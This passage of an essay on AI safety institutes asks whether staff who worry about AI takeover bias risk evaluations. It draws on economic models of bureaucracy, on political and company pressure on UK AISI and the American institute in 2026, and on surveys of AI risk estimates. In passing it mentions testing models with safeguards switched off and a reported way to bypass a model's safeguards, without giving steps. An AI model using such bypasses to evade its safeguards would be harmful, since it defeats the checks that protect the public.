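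A zealot will turn down a better-paid private job only if staying makes enough difference to policy. Suppose a zealot values policy at 100 after staying on as an expert, at 80 if another zealot takes over, and at 40 if a slacker does. The private job pays 30 more, measured on the same scale. If a quarter of the possible replacements are zealots, policy after the zealot leaves is worth 50 on average. Leaving would lose 50 in policy and gain 30 in pay, so the zealot stays. If nine in ten are zealots, the average rises to 76. Leaving would then lose only 24 in policy for the same 30 in pay, so the zealot leaves.

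A government can therefore have too many zealots to choose from. Gailmard and Patty find that when nearly everyone who might take the job cares about policy, each can leave the work of becoming an expert to the others, and nobody does it. The arrangement also fails if jobs are insecure, government pay is far too low, expertise is too hard to acquire, or officials' aims differ so much from the legislature's that it gives them no discretion.

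Job security is a weak point at the AI institutes, which have relied on some temporary appointments and staff still on probation. Someone who may soon have to leave has less reason to learn things that are useful only inside government.

The theory also implies that official risk thresholds would have a drawback. Believers may be attracted partly by the freedom to use their own thresholds, and ministers would reduce that freedom by setting official ones. Paying more than private employers would keep more staff, but in the theory it would also keep slackers, who would still have no reason to become experts.

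The claim that only zealots acquire expertise probably goes too far for AI testing, because it depends on at least some of the expertise being worthless elsewhere. AI companies also test their own products, so an engineer with no interest in catastrophe could learn to evaluate AI models at an institute and then use the skill to get a job at one of those companies. It is more plausible that people who don't care about the mission will leave once they have learned enough to earn more.

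### An adviser who wants to change the minister's mind

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) comes closest to the case of a believer, because it studies advisers who differ from a decision maker only in their prior beliefs about what is true. The adviser and the decision maker want the same thing, and each knows what the other thinks. Working harder makes the adviser more likely to find evidence, which the adviser can show or hide but can't fake.

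Suppose a minister must decide how strictly to treat a new AI model. The right level of strictness depends on how dangerous the model is, which nobody knows. On some scale, the minister's best guess at the right level is 0 and an adviser's is 10. Both measure the harm of a wrong decision by the square of its distance from the right level, so being wrong by 4 is four times as bad as being wrong by 2.

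Now suppose good evidence indicates level *s* and moves each of them four-fifths of the way there from their first guess. The minister chooses 0.8*s*. The adviser would have chosen 0.8*s* + 2, because a fifth of the adviser's first guess of 10 remains. Their disagreement has shrunk from 10 to 2. Since harm grows with the square of the error, the part of the expected harm that the adviser attributes to this disagreement falls from 100 to 4.

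The adviser gains 96 by bringing evidence, on top of whatever the adviser and the minister both gain from knowing more. Che and Kartik call this the persuasion motive. An adviser who had started at 0 would not get this extra gain. The minister expects the evidence to persuade the adviser of the minister's view.

An adviser with a known opinion has a second incentive to work harder, which is to avoid coming back with nothing. If an adviser known to be worried about AI reports finding nothing, the minister may suspect that the adviser found reassuring evidence and withheld it. The minister then becomes a little less strict, which is the opposite of what the adviser wants. Che and Kartik give the example of Kenneth Starr, the special counsel who investigated President Clinton and whom the public generally saw as leaning right. If Starr had found no evidence, people would have taken this as a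 stronger sign of innocence than the same result from a counsel who leaned left.

The minister is right to be suspicious, because the adviser hides some evidence. Suppose the minister chooses −1 when the adviser says nothing, and the adviser finds evidence indicating −4. If the adviser reveals it, the minister will choose −3.2. The adviser now thinks −1.2 would be right, which is much closer to −1 than to −3.2, so the adviser says nothing. If the evidence instead indicates −10, revealing it leads the minister to choose −8. The adviser thinks −6 would be right, which is closer to −8 than to −1, so the adviser reveals it. A believer who behaved like this would hide mildly reassuring results and report strongly reassuring ones.

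If advisers always collected the same amount of evidence, the minister would do best with one who shared the minister's prior and hid nothing. Che and Kartik prove that when the amount depends on the adviser's effort, the minister is better off with some difference of opinion. If the difference is small, the adviser hides very little, and the extra effort more than makes up for what the adviser hides. Che and Kartik do not show that a large difference is better than a small one.

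They also consider advisers who share the minister's prior but put too much faith in their own evidence. The minister does best with the most overconfident of these. Such an adviser thinks evidence is worth a great deal of effort and has no reason to hide it, and the minister can discount the evidence as necessary.

The argument for advisers who disagree with the minister favours believers only if the minister is not one. The further an adviser's prior beliefs are from the minister's, the stronger the motive to search for evidence, so a sceptic advising a worried minister has as strong a motive as a believer advising a sceptical one. In Washington, where President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, believers would have the strongest motive. In Britain, the prime minister has publicly adopted the worry, partly on UK AISI's advice. A sceptic at the institute might now search harder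 than a believer would, but for evidence that AI is safe.

The case for hiring believers depends on the minister keeping the decision. An adviser who can decide alone doesn't have to persuade anyone or explain a lack of evidence. Che and Kartik therefore think that handing over authority can reduce an adviser's effort. Gailmard and Patty seem to recommend the opposite, since the zealots in their model work in return for discretion. The two findings are compatible if an institute lets its staff choose which dangers to investigate, which might keep them in the job, while ministers decide what to do about the findings. UK AISI, which can't block a release, already works roughly like this. An enforcement body such as the EU AI Office would lose more of the benefit of hiring believers if the same people tested the product and decided the penalty.

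The argument is much weaker when the minister can't verify the evidence, as with a forecast about unbuilt AI systems. If an adviser can offer only unsupported statements, extra work doesn't make those statements more persuasive, and Che and Kartik doubt that a difference of opinion would still increase effort. They also note that an extreme adviser may search less when the minister has only a limited range of options, because new evidence is unlikely to change the adviser's mind about which one is best.

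The minister also needs to know what the adviser already believed. If an institute presents its staff as neutral, a minister won't think to ask what a believer has left out. And if all the available advisers held the same beliefs beforehand, the minister can't choose one whose views are closer to or further from the minister's own.

### Keen officials and a cooler reviewer

A government might get a keen official's effort without the bias by having that official look for problems and someone else decide how to respond. Bubb and Warren (2014), in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, use this idea to explain why American presidents appoint regulators with stronger views than their own and then have the White House review the regulators' proposals. In their argument, presidents know these regulators are biased and choose them for that reason.

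In Bubb and Warren's 2012 draft, the official searches for something worth regulating, such as an unknown pollutant, and then decides how strict the rule should be. Writing *b* for the benefit of each unit of strictness, the official's payoff is

γ · (*k* · *b* · *s* − *s*²/2) − ψ(*e*)

In this formula, *s* is the strictness of the rule, *s*²/2 is its cost to society, and *k* is the weight the official gives to the benefits. A president who weighs benefits and costs equally has a *k* of 1, and a keen environmental official might have 1.2. The share of society's gain that the official personally feels is γ, which is less than 1. The term ψ(*e*) is the burden on the official of searching hard enough to find a pollutant with probability *e*.

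An official who is free to choose the strictness will set it at *k* times *b*. The table shows how much finding one pollutant is worth, before subtracting the cost of the search, to a president with a *k* of 1 and to several possible officials. It uses a *b* of 10 and leaves out γ, which scales every payoff equally.

| Official's *k* | Who sets the strictness | Strictness | Value to the president | Value to the official |
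|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the official | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.2 | the official | 12 | 48 | 72 |
| 2 | the official | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 1.2 | a reviewer with a *k* of 1 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | a reviewer with a *k* of 1 | 10 | 50 | 150 |

If there is no reviewer and the president replaces an official whose *k* is 1 with one whose *k* is 1.2, the rule will be slightly too strict, and the president will gain 48 instead of 50 from each pollutant found. But the new official has 72 at stake instead of 50, so will search harder. If that raises the chance of finding a pollutant from 50% to 60%, the president's expected gain rises from 25 to 28.8. An official with a *k* of 2 would search even harder, but would make a rule so strict that the president would gain nothing from it.

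With a reviewer, the official with a *k* of 2 becomes useful, because the official still has 150 at stake and the president still gets the full 50. In the simplest version of the theory, the president appoints the keenest official available. The president also chooses a reviewer who leans slightly towards the official's side, because an official who expects the reviewer to weaken every proposal has less reason to search. Bubb and Warren conclude that the president always does better with a reviewer than without one.

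At an AI safety institute, the equivalent would be to let believers search for dangerous abilities while people with more typical views decided how serious the findings were. This works only if the reviewers can learn what the believers know. Suppose a rule's benefit per unit of strictness is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and only the official has found out that it is 1. A reviewer with a *k* of 1 would set the strictness at 1 if told, and at 2, the average, if the official seemed not to know. An official with a *k* of 1.4 wants a strictness of 1.4, which is closer to 1 than to 2, and so reports the finding. An official with a *k* of 1.6 wants 1.6, which is closer to 2, and so hides the finding. A president who needs the information may therefore have to appoint a less extreme official.

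Bubb and Warren suggest that presidents can more safely appoint keener officials where public comments and required cost-benefit analyses help the reviewer find out what the official knows. They expect less extreme appointments in highly technical areas where few competing interest groups supply information. AI testing is highly technical, although companies can supply plenty of information when they want to dispute a finding. Outsiders can't help a reviewer spot omissions in test reports that CAISSI doesn't publish.

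Which direction of bias is useful also depends on the government's aims. A president who mainly wants to loosen existing rules may prefer an official even more hostile to regulation, since that official will work harder to find rules to relax. The next president may want the opposite. Bubb and Warren argue that using committed officials in this way makes policy swing further with each change of party.

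Their draft illustrates the theory with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency. By 1969 many people thought it barely functioned. President Nixon wanted it to seek out problems more energetically, and his new chairman, Caspar Weinberger, dismissed 18 of its 31 most senior staff in about six months. The next chairman replaced about a third of the middle and lower ranks with people strongly committed to protecting consumers. He also gave two senior posts to "card-carrying activist Democrats", with the White House's consent. The commission became much more aggressive. A Republican senator, Ted Stevens, told a later nominee for chairman that he hoped to see "a real zealot in terms of consumer affairs".

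The commission's chairman from 1977 went further. One of its lawyers said that, under him, a Harvard graduate with slightly lower marks who had run a legal aid programme would have been chosen over one with perfect marks and no public service. The commission's proposal to restrict television advertising aimed at children caused a backlash, and Congress curtailed the commission's activities.

Bubb and Warren use this history to illustrate their theory, not to test it. Congress had also given the commission new powers in 1975, so committed staff were not the only reason it did more. As an independent agency, it was outside the president's direct control and lacked the kind of reviewer their theory recommends. An AI safety institute that provoked a similar backlash might suffer sooner, because companies that voluntarily give it their models could stop without waiting for Congress or Parliament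 to act.

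## The case that companies and politicians distort judgments more

An AI company that dislikes an institute's findings can refuse to let it test the next model, and a government can replace the institute's director or forbid it to publish. Some critics think these powers distort risk judgments far more than staff beliefs do. They expect the pressure mostly to make institutes reassure the public or stay silent, because companies want to sell their models and governments want the investment. If they are right, even an institute full of believers could tell the public too little about the dangers.

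### Dependence on access

CAISSI's test of a Chinese model in July 2026 illustrates how much an institute needs the companies. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which uses the institute's abbreviation at the time, the staff downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on their own servers, without needing its maker's permission. To measure the most that American models could do, they used versions that the public can't get, with some safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. An institute without those versions might badly underestimate what a criminal could do after getting round the safeguards.

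A company can influence what an institute publishes without threatening anyone. Suppose publishing an embarrassing result does 10 units of good but carries a 20% chance that the company stops supplying models. If access to future models is worth 40 units, the expected loss is 8 and the institute should publish. If access is worth 80, the expected loss is 16 and the institute does better to withhold the result. A believer in AI risk is more likely to use the higher figure, because someone who expects much more dangerous models soon has more reason to protect access to them. That could lead a believer to soften a warning about a current model.

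No company is known to have cut off an institute's access to punish it for a finding. The 17-day interruption to UK AISI's access in September 2026 came at the White House's request. Companies also publish some of UK AISI's findings. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that the American institute found. Evaluators can therefore find faults even though they depend on companies for access. But the companies chose to disclose these faults, so they are poor evidence of how a company would treat a finding that threatened a release.

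The American institute also relies on industry for some of its tests. In October 2026 Scale, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark's purpose as helping government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Whoever writes such a test helps decide what counts as dangerous, and Scale has a reason to avoid offending the developers who are its customers, though nothing suggests that DualChem is lenient.

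### Jobs before and after

Several senior people at the institutes came from the companies. Christiano and Leung had worked at OpenAI, and Collin Burns, whom the Commerce Department chose in April 2026 to lead the American institute, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, moved in the other direction, joining Anthropic after leaving the institute in 2025. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a company has a reason not to make enemies there, as does a drug reviewer who may later work for a drug maker. But a company might also want to hire whoever finds its worst faults.

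American law deals with the clearest conflicts of interest. Federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of an employer with whom they are negotiating a job. An ethics regulation also generally bars them for a year from working on matters involving a former employer, unless their agency decides otherwise. British civil servants need approval for some of the jobs they take within two years of leaving. Hoping for a job offer one day breaks none of these rules. A strict ban on past ties would be hard to apply because so much of the field's expertise comes from a few companies.

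Williams complains that effective altruists are too close to the AI companies and "too open to handing the future to AI". This is a charge of leniency, whereas critics usually accuse believers in AI risk of exaggerating the danger. An evaluator who thinks powerful AI is coming anyway may want a careful company to build it first, and may be reluctant to damage that company.

Both charges could be true of the same person. An evaluator who fears AI in general might still trust the company where old friends work, and so write an alarming forecast about the technology but a lenient report on that company's model.

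Ties to a company don't necessarily lead officials to play down risk, either. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) concerns a senior adviser in the Biden White House who hired staff before the institute existed. The adviser and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Some people called this a conflict of interest. Anthropic often warns about the dangers of AI, so an official who wanted to please it might sound more worried, at least about its rivals.

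### The American institute in 2026

Political pressure is easier to document. In February 2026 the Defense Department effectively blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Two months later, Burns left his post as head of the institute after four days. Straight Arrow News reports that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the White House intervened partly out of hostility to the company.

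The Commerce Department gave Mitchell a milder account, saying that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when it chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. A spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve, but neither mentioned Anthropic. If the press accounts are right, the White House screened out Burns because of his former employer. Applied widely, such screening would also remove many believers in AI risk.

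In May the department took down a section of its website about the institute's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explaining why. In an executive order on 2 June, Trump told the Treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Under the order, the NSA director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*).

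A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article, which named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing.

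That same month the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Straight Arrow News reported. Anthropic couldn't immediately tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Transformer reports that the institute seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but that its evaluations had little apparent influence on the government's decision. According to Transformer, that decision came out of a "war of influence" among officials, business leaders and others with access to the president.

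Fall resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, cited public reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, and asked the commerce secretary to justify their removal.

By October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. This comes from a report by The Information, relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited the two men to help manage the institute. In a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said the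 government had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. Both former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

### The government's reasons

The Wall Street Journal linked the June instruction to growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The security concern deserves some weight, because a detailed account of which model breaks into computers best, and how, could help an attacker. It is a weaker reason to withhold a short statement that a model passed or failed. Budd, a Republican senator, agreed with the administration about security but asked it to let the institute publish "to the extent possible".

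A White House official gave a different reason for the October move, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Supporters argue that closer ties could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry.

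Britain offers some evidence that closeness to politicians gives an institute influence. Leung advised the prime minister on AI while serving as UK AISI's chief technology officer, and Transformer judges the British institute to have more influence across government than the American one. The prime minister has also repeated UK AISI's warnings in public. But UK AISI has far more money and staff than the American institute, so its connections may not explain its influence.

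Influence in Washington can disappear when one person leaves. For eight months Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, coordinated the departments and agencies working on AI. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap that followed staff upheavals there. A bill in Congress would make the institute more durable by writing its role into law and authorising $20 million a year, compared with about $15 million in 2026, including part of a government loan. A president could still choose its director but would find it harder to sideline the institute altogether.

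### Has anyone altered a finding?

The events of 2026 show that politicians could remove the institute's leaders, limit what it published and ignore its advice. An official with that much power could probably also pressure evaluators to change a result, but there is no public evidence that any official changed a score or rewrote a conclusion. Two sources told Transformer in July that the institute was still testing advanced models as before.

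The institute continued to publish some work after the reported order. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 came out on 8 July, a month later, and NIST's website lists later work, including an evaluation of a Chinese model released in August and a joint test with UK AISI. The last listed test devoted to an American model predates the institute's renaming in June 2025. The order may therefore have ended fewer public reports on American models than the headlines suggested, because the institute had been publishing almost none.

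It did publish some American scores for comparison. One test in the GLM-5.2 assessment measures how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and the Chinese model 21.4%. Releasing that result would make little sense if the aim was to hide how capable Mythos was. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared another Chinese model with unnamed American ones. Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps of a simulated attack on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. The institutes had called the result preliminary, but Lutnick used it to celebrate American leadership, which shows that a politician can mislead people about a finding without changing it.

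The clearest change in content was the omission of censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, warned about censorship in Chinese models, but the GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on it. The administration's own AI plan had directed the institute to study the subject and publish its findings where appropriate. Khanna complained about the omission, and nobody has publicly explained it. It doesn't fit the theory that politicians want to protect American companies, since an account of Chinese censorship would help those companies.

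Hale (2026) reported in September, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over how little they disclose about their AI tests. The administration reached an agreement with the group that month but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

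How much a reader can learn from an unpublished test result depends on who withholds it and when. Suppose a fifth of models are dangerous and a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. If a government keeps every result secret, a reader should still put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%. If it publishes only the clean results, an unpublished result means the test flagged the model, and a reader who knows the policy should raise that estimate to 50%. A reader who doesn't know it will stay at 20% and underestimate the danger. An order to withhold every result is therefore less misleading than an order to withhold only the bad ones.

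When an institute stays silent about its results, companies can also describe them in its place. Anthropic had a reason to show that its models were safe while it was negotiating over them in June. It said afterwards that the institute's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well have thought so, but readers have only Anthropic's account.

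### Pressure in the other direction

The June restrictions on Anthropic also count against the claim that politics pushes mainly towards reassurance. If Anthropic described the researchers' opinion correctly, the politicians were more alarmed than the evaluators. The White House said it had first threatened restrictions after learning that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had also failed to appreciate "the ideological differences" between it and the administration.

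Members of Congress later complained that the government had cited an undisclosed security concern, which turned out to be a narrow way to bypass a model's safeguards. They accepted that the concern might have been real but warned about decisions that were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", CyberScoop reported. Political bias may be better described as helping companies in favour and hurting those out of favour.

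### Why opposite biases may not cancel

If believers exaggerate danger and politicians suppress warnings, the public can get about the right number of warnings but still be misinformed about which models are dangerous. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and worried evaluators warn about 95% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the safe ones. They issue 67 warnings, of which 19 are correct. Officials then block two warnings in three without knowing which are correct. About 22 get through, close to the 20 that perfect evaluators would have issued. But only about 6 of those concern dangerous models. The other 16 are false alarms, and about 14 dangerous models get no public warning.

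The two biases can also affect different kinds of advice. Believers have the most room to let their views shape forecasts, while companies and politicians have the most to gain from controlling reports on particular products. A government could therefore receive an exaggerated forecast about future AI and no usable information about the models already on sale, and neither error would correct the other.

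Each bias may make the other worse. Evaluators have a reason to overstate a warning if they expect their superiors to tone it down, and superiors who suspect exaggeration may then tone it down further.

Political control could also change who works at an institute. In Gailmard and Patty's theory, committed officials accept low pay in return for influence over policy. An institute that can't publish freely and whose advice the government ignores offers little influence, so believers in AI risk may be among the first to leave. ABC News reports that staff have left the American institute, but there is no public record of what they believed.

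## Do institute staff hold unusual beliefs, and did they bring them?

Critics and defenders of the AI safety institutes mostly agree that the staff worry about AI more than other experts do. No known survey has covered the staff themselves, so the evidence comes from a few public estimates by senior people and from surveys of similar groups.

Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist in mid-2026, has put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Paul Christiano, the American institute's former head of safety, at 46%, but warns that people on the list meant different things by "doom". Both figures are high, but two leaders' estimates don't show what more than 100 technical staff believe, and neither source shows whether the estimate came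 before the job.

### How far safety researchers differ from other AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey from October 2023, is the usual benchmark for AI researchers' views. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", meaning that humanity loses control of its future for good. The median answer was 5%. Two similar questions had medians of 5% and 10%.

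*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* has the newest figures for people who work on AI risk. It covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026 and agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of existential risk was 25%. The organisers gave no response rate, and the question didn't mention AI, so respondents could have counted nuclear war or a pandemic. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and the person who ran the survey accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk.

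Grace and colleagues also report the results of a 2022 forecasting study, which included superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

| Group | Year | People | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | extinction or disempowerment from AI, no deadline |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | 59 | 25% | extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 |
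| Existential risk specialists | 2022 | 15 | 4.75% | extinction from AI by 2100 |
| Experts on AI, nuclear or biological risks | 2022 | 59 | 2% to 3%, depending on field | extinction from AI by 2100 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 88 | 0.38% | extinction from AI by 2100 |

To move from the AI researchers' median of 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to the safety leaders' 25% (odds of 1 to 3), someone would need evidence more than six times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. But the groups overlap. A quarter of the safety leaders gave 14% or less, while 47% of the AI researchers gave more than 10%. An institute that chose a safety researcher over another AI researcher without asking about extinction could easily hire the less worried of the two.

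*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) put the same questions to safety researchers and other AI experts. Of 1,090 people invited, 111 replied. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The averages were close on whether safety work often wastes time, at 2.14 for safety researchers, 2.29 for academics and 1.86 for people in industry.

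The gap on catastrophic risk is large, but it comes from very few responses. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. Each of their nine average scores is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. The survey is decent evidence that safety researchers are more worried than their colleagues, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

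Worry about AI catastrophe looks less unusual when catastrophe is defined more mildly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the American national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported that survey. Even so, an institute that replaced its safety researchers with security officials might still have staff who worry about catastrophe.

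An evaluator can put the chance of extinction this century at 25% and still think it very unlikely that the model they are testing could help anyone build a weapon. None of these figures is therefore the prior an evaluator needs when testing a particular model.

### Who answers the survey

People who answer a survey select themselves, much as job applicants do. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 AI researchers are worried about extinction. If 24% of the worried researchers and 11% of the others reply, the survey gets 72 replies from worried researchers and 77 from the rest. The response rate is about 15%, and worried researchers make up 48% of the respondents but 30% of the field.

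A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that many unconcerned researchers had never opened the survey. Grace, in *FAQ*, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The best reply is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Interest in the subject probably isn't why these people took part.

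Indifferent researchers who replied may still differ from those who didn't. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in industry and authors with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to take part, but answers about risk varied little with industry work or seniority.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a rival University College London survey, answered by more than 4,000 AI researchers, under a headline that says it "suggests not". Grace gives a response rate of 4% for what appears to be the same survey. When so few people reply, a small difference in who replies can change the result.

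The wording of questions may matter even more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports suspicions that Grace and colleagues, whose survey had funding linked to effective altruism, framed its extinction questions to suit the movement. Grace says there was little reason to please funders because money for such work is easy to find. In the 2022 forecasting study, members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of the odds of rare events.

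A survey of institute staff could be biased in the opposite direction. After the White House reportedly pushed out Collin Burns over his ties to Anthropic, American evaluators who fear a catastrophe might prefer not to say so.

### What is known about sorting in public bodies

Researchers know much more about which party American officials belong to than about what they think of AI. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched about 2 million federal employees to voter records. These were roughly two-thirds of the employees whose names they had for 1997 to 2019. In a working-paper version (2021), they reported that Democrats were the largest group in the civil service and were more overrepresented at senior levels. Observable characteristics of the staff largely explained why Democrats advanced faster.

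About 80% of political appointees were Democrats under Clinton and Obama, and about 30% under Bush and Trump, but the Democratic share of career civil servants hardly changed. If beliefs about AI are as stable among career staff as party affiliation, an institute's first hires could shape it through several changes of government, at least where staff have secure jobs. Most of the American institute's staff lacked that security in 2025.

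Spenkuch and colleagues also followed about 15,000 procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government, and compared each officer's contracts under presidents of the officer's own party with those under presidents of the other party. Cost overruns were higher under the other party by about 1% of a contract's initial value, which made the average overrun about 6% larger. The researchers suspect low morale was the cause, because the officers' workloads and types of contract did not change noticeably, and federal employees reported more effort in surveys when their party held the White House.

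This seems to contradict Che and Kartik's theory that advisers work harder when they disagree with the minister. But the adviser in their theory hopes to change the minister's mind, while a procurement officer overseeing a building contract has nobody to persuade. An evaluator at UK AISI, whose letter the prime minister read out to a committee, is more like the adviser, while one at CAISSI, which can't publish freely, may be more like the procurement officer. The study doesn't show in either case that people with strong beliefs reach wrong conclusions, because an overrun measures how well officers manage contracts, not how they judge evidence.

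Voter records show little about why people chose their jobs. A 2019 study of applicants to the German police, by the economists Guido Friebel, Michael Kosfeld and Gerd Thielmann, gives better evidence. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenters increase the sum, and the second player decides how much to give back. Applicants gave back more than people who hadn't applied. In another game, they spent more of their own money to reward cooperative players and punish selfish ones. They had not yet joined the police, so they can't have learned this behavior on the job.

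In a 2020 study, Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee changed who applied for a new health job in Zambia by varying the advertisements. Some places got advertisements that stressed career prospects, and others got ones that stressed service to the community. The career advertisements drew applicants who cared less about helping others on average, but also drew more talented ones. The people hired through them were about as public-spirited as the other recruits and did the job better. Child malnutrition fell by about a quarter more in the places where they worked.

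An advertisement can change who applies without changing who is hired in the same way, because a selection panel still chooses among the applicants. If UK AISI's recruitment page attracts believers, the panel could offset that or add to it. Neither the police study nor the Zambian one measured beliefs about facts. They show that people choose jobs according to their motives, so it is plausible that fear of AI also affects who applies, but they don't show by how much.

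### How to tell selection from learning

A survey of current staff would not show whether they were worried about AI before they joined. Toxicologists' attitudes to chemical risks, for example, differ by employer, but a single survey can't show whether the job or the attitude came first. To find out, an institute would have to survey people before they start and again after a year, and keep track of those who leave.

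Suppose AI researchers elsewhere put the chance of catastrophe at 5% on average, and an institute's 100 new recruits average 18% on arrival. Within a year, 20 recruits leave, whose average on arrival was 10%. The 80 who stay averaged 20% on arrival and now average 23%.

| Step | Calculation | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Who joined | 18% − 5% | 13 points |
| Who left | 20% − 18% | 2 points |
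| Changed minds among those who stayed | 23% − 20% | 3 points |

A survey at the end of the year would show only the total gap of 18 points. Even the 3-point rise might not come from working at the institute, because an alarming new model could have worried everyone. If the figure for the researchers elsewhere also rose by 3 points that year, working at the institute probably added nothing.

Asking applicants as well as recruits about their beliefs would separate the effect of who applies from the effect of whom the institute picks. But applicants may give the answers they think the hiring panel wants, so an outside researcher should collect the answers and keep them from the panel.

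*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. The median estimate of the risk was between 40% and 60% before the event began, so the speakers can't have caused it. The study compares this with a median of 5% among AI researchers and attributes the gap partly to self-selection. It also points to differences between the two populations, changes in question wording and the more than two years between the surveys.

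Tracking who leaves matters because an institute's staff can become more worried on average without anyone changing their mind. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Public Sector Personnel Economics*, extend Gailmard and Patty's theory to agencies whose staff learn skills that private employers want. In their model, people who care only about pay learn the skills and leave, while people who care about policy stay. They illustrate this with two US Treasury offices. In 2011, 8.7% of staff left the office that examines banks, compared with 4.6% at the office that manages the public debt, where staff learn skills that are worth little elsewhere. The figures don't show which staff cared about policy. AI testers' skills do have value elsewhere, so institutes could see the same pattern. But if political interference drives out believers first, departures could make the remaining staff less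 worried on average.

Even a survey on the first day would be too late to record some people's original views. A recruit who became worried about AI risk during a fellowship two years earlier would count as selected by the institute, although the fellowship may have changed their mind.

### Belief as a sign of expertise

Defenders of the institutes explain the gap differently. They say that people who study the evidence become worried and then look for work on the problem. If they are right, preferring believers would partly mean preferring people who know the subject.

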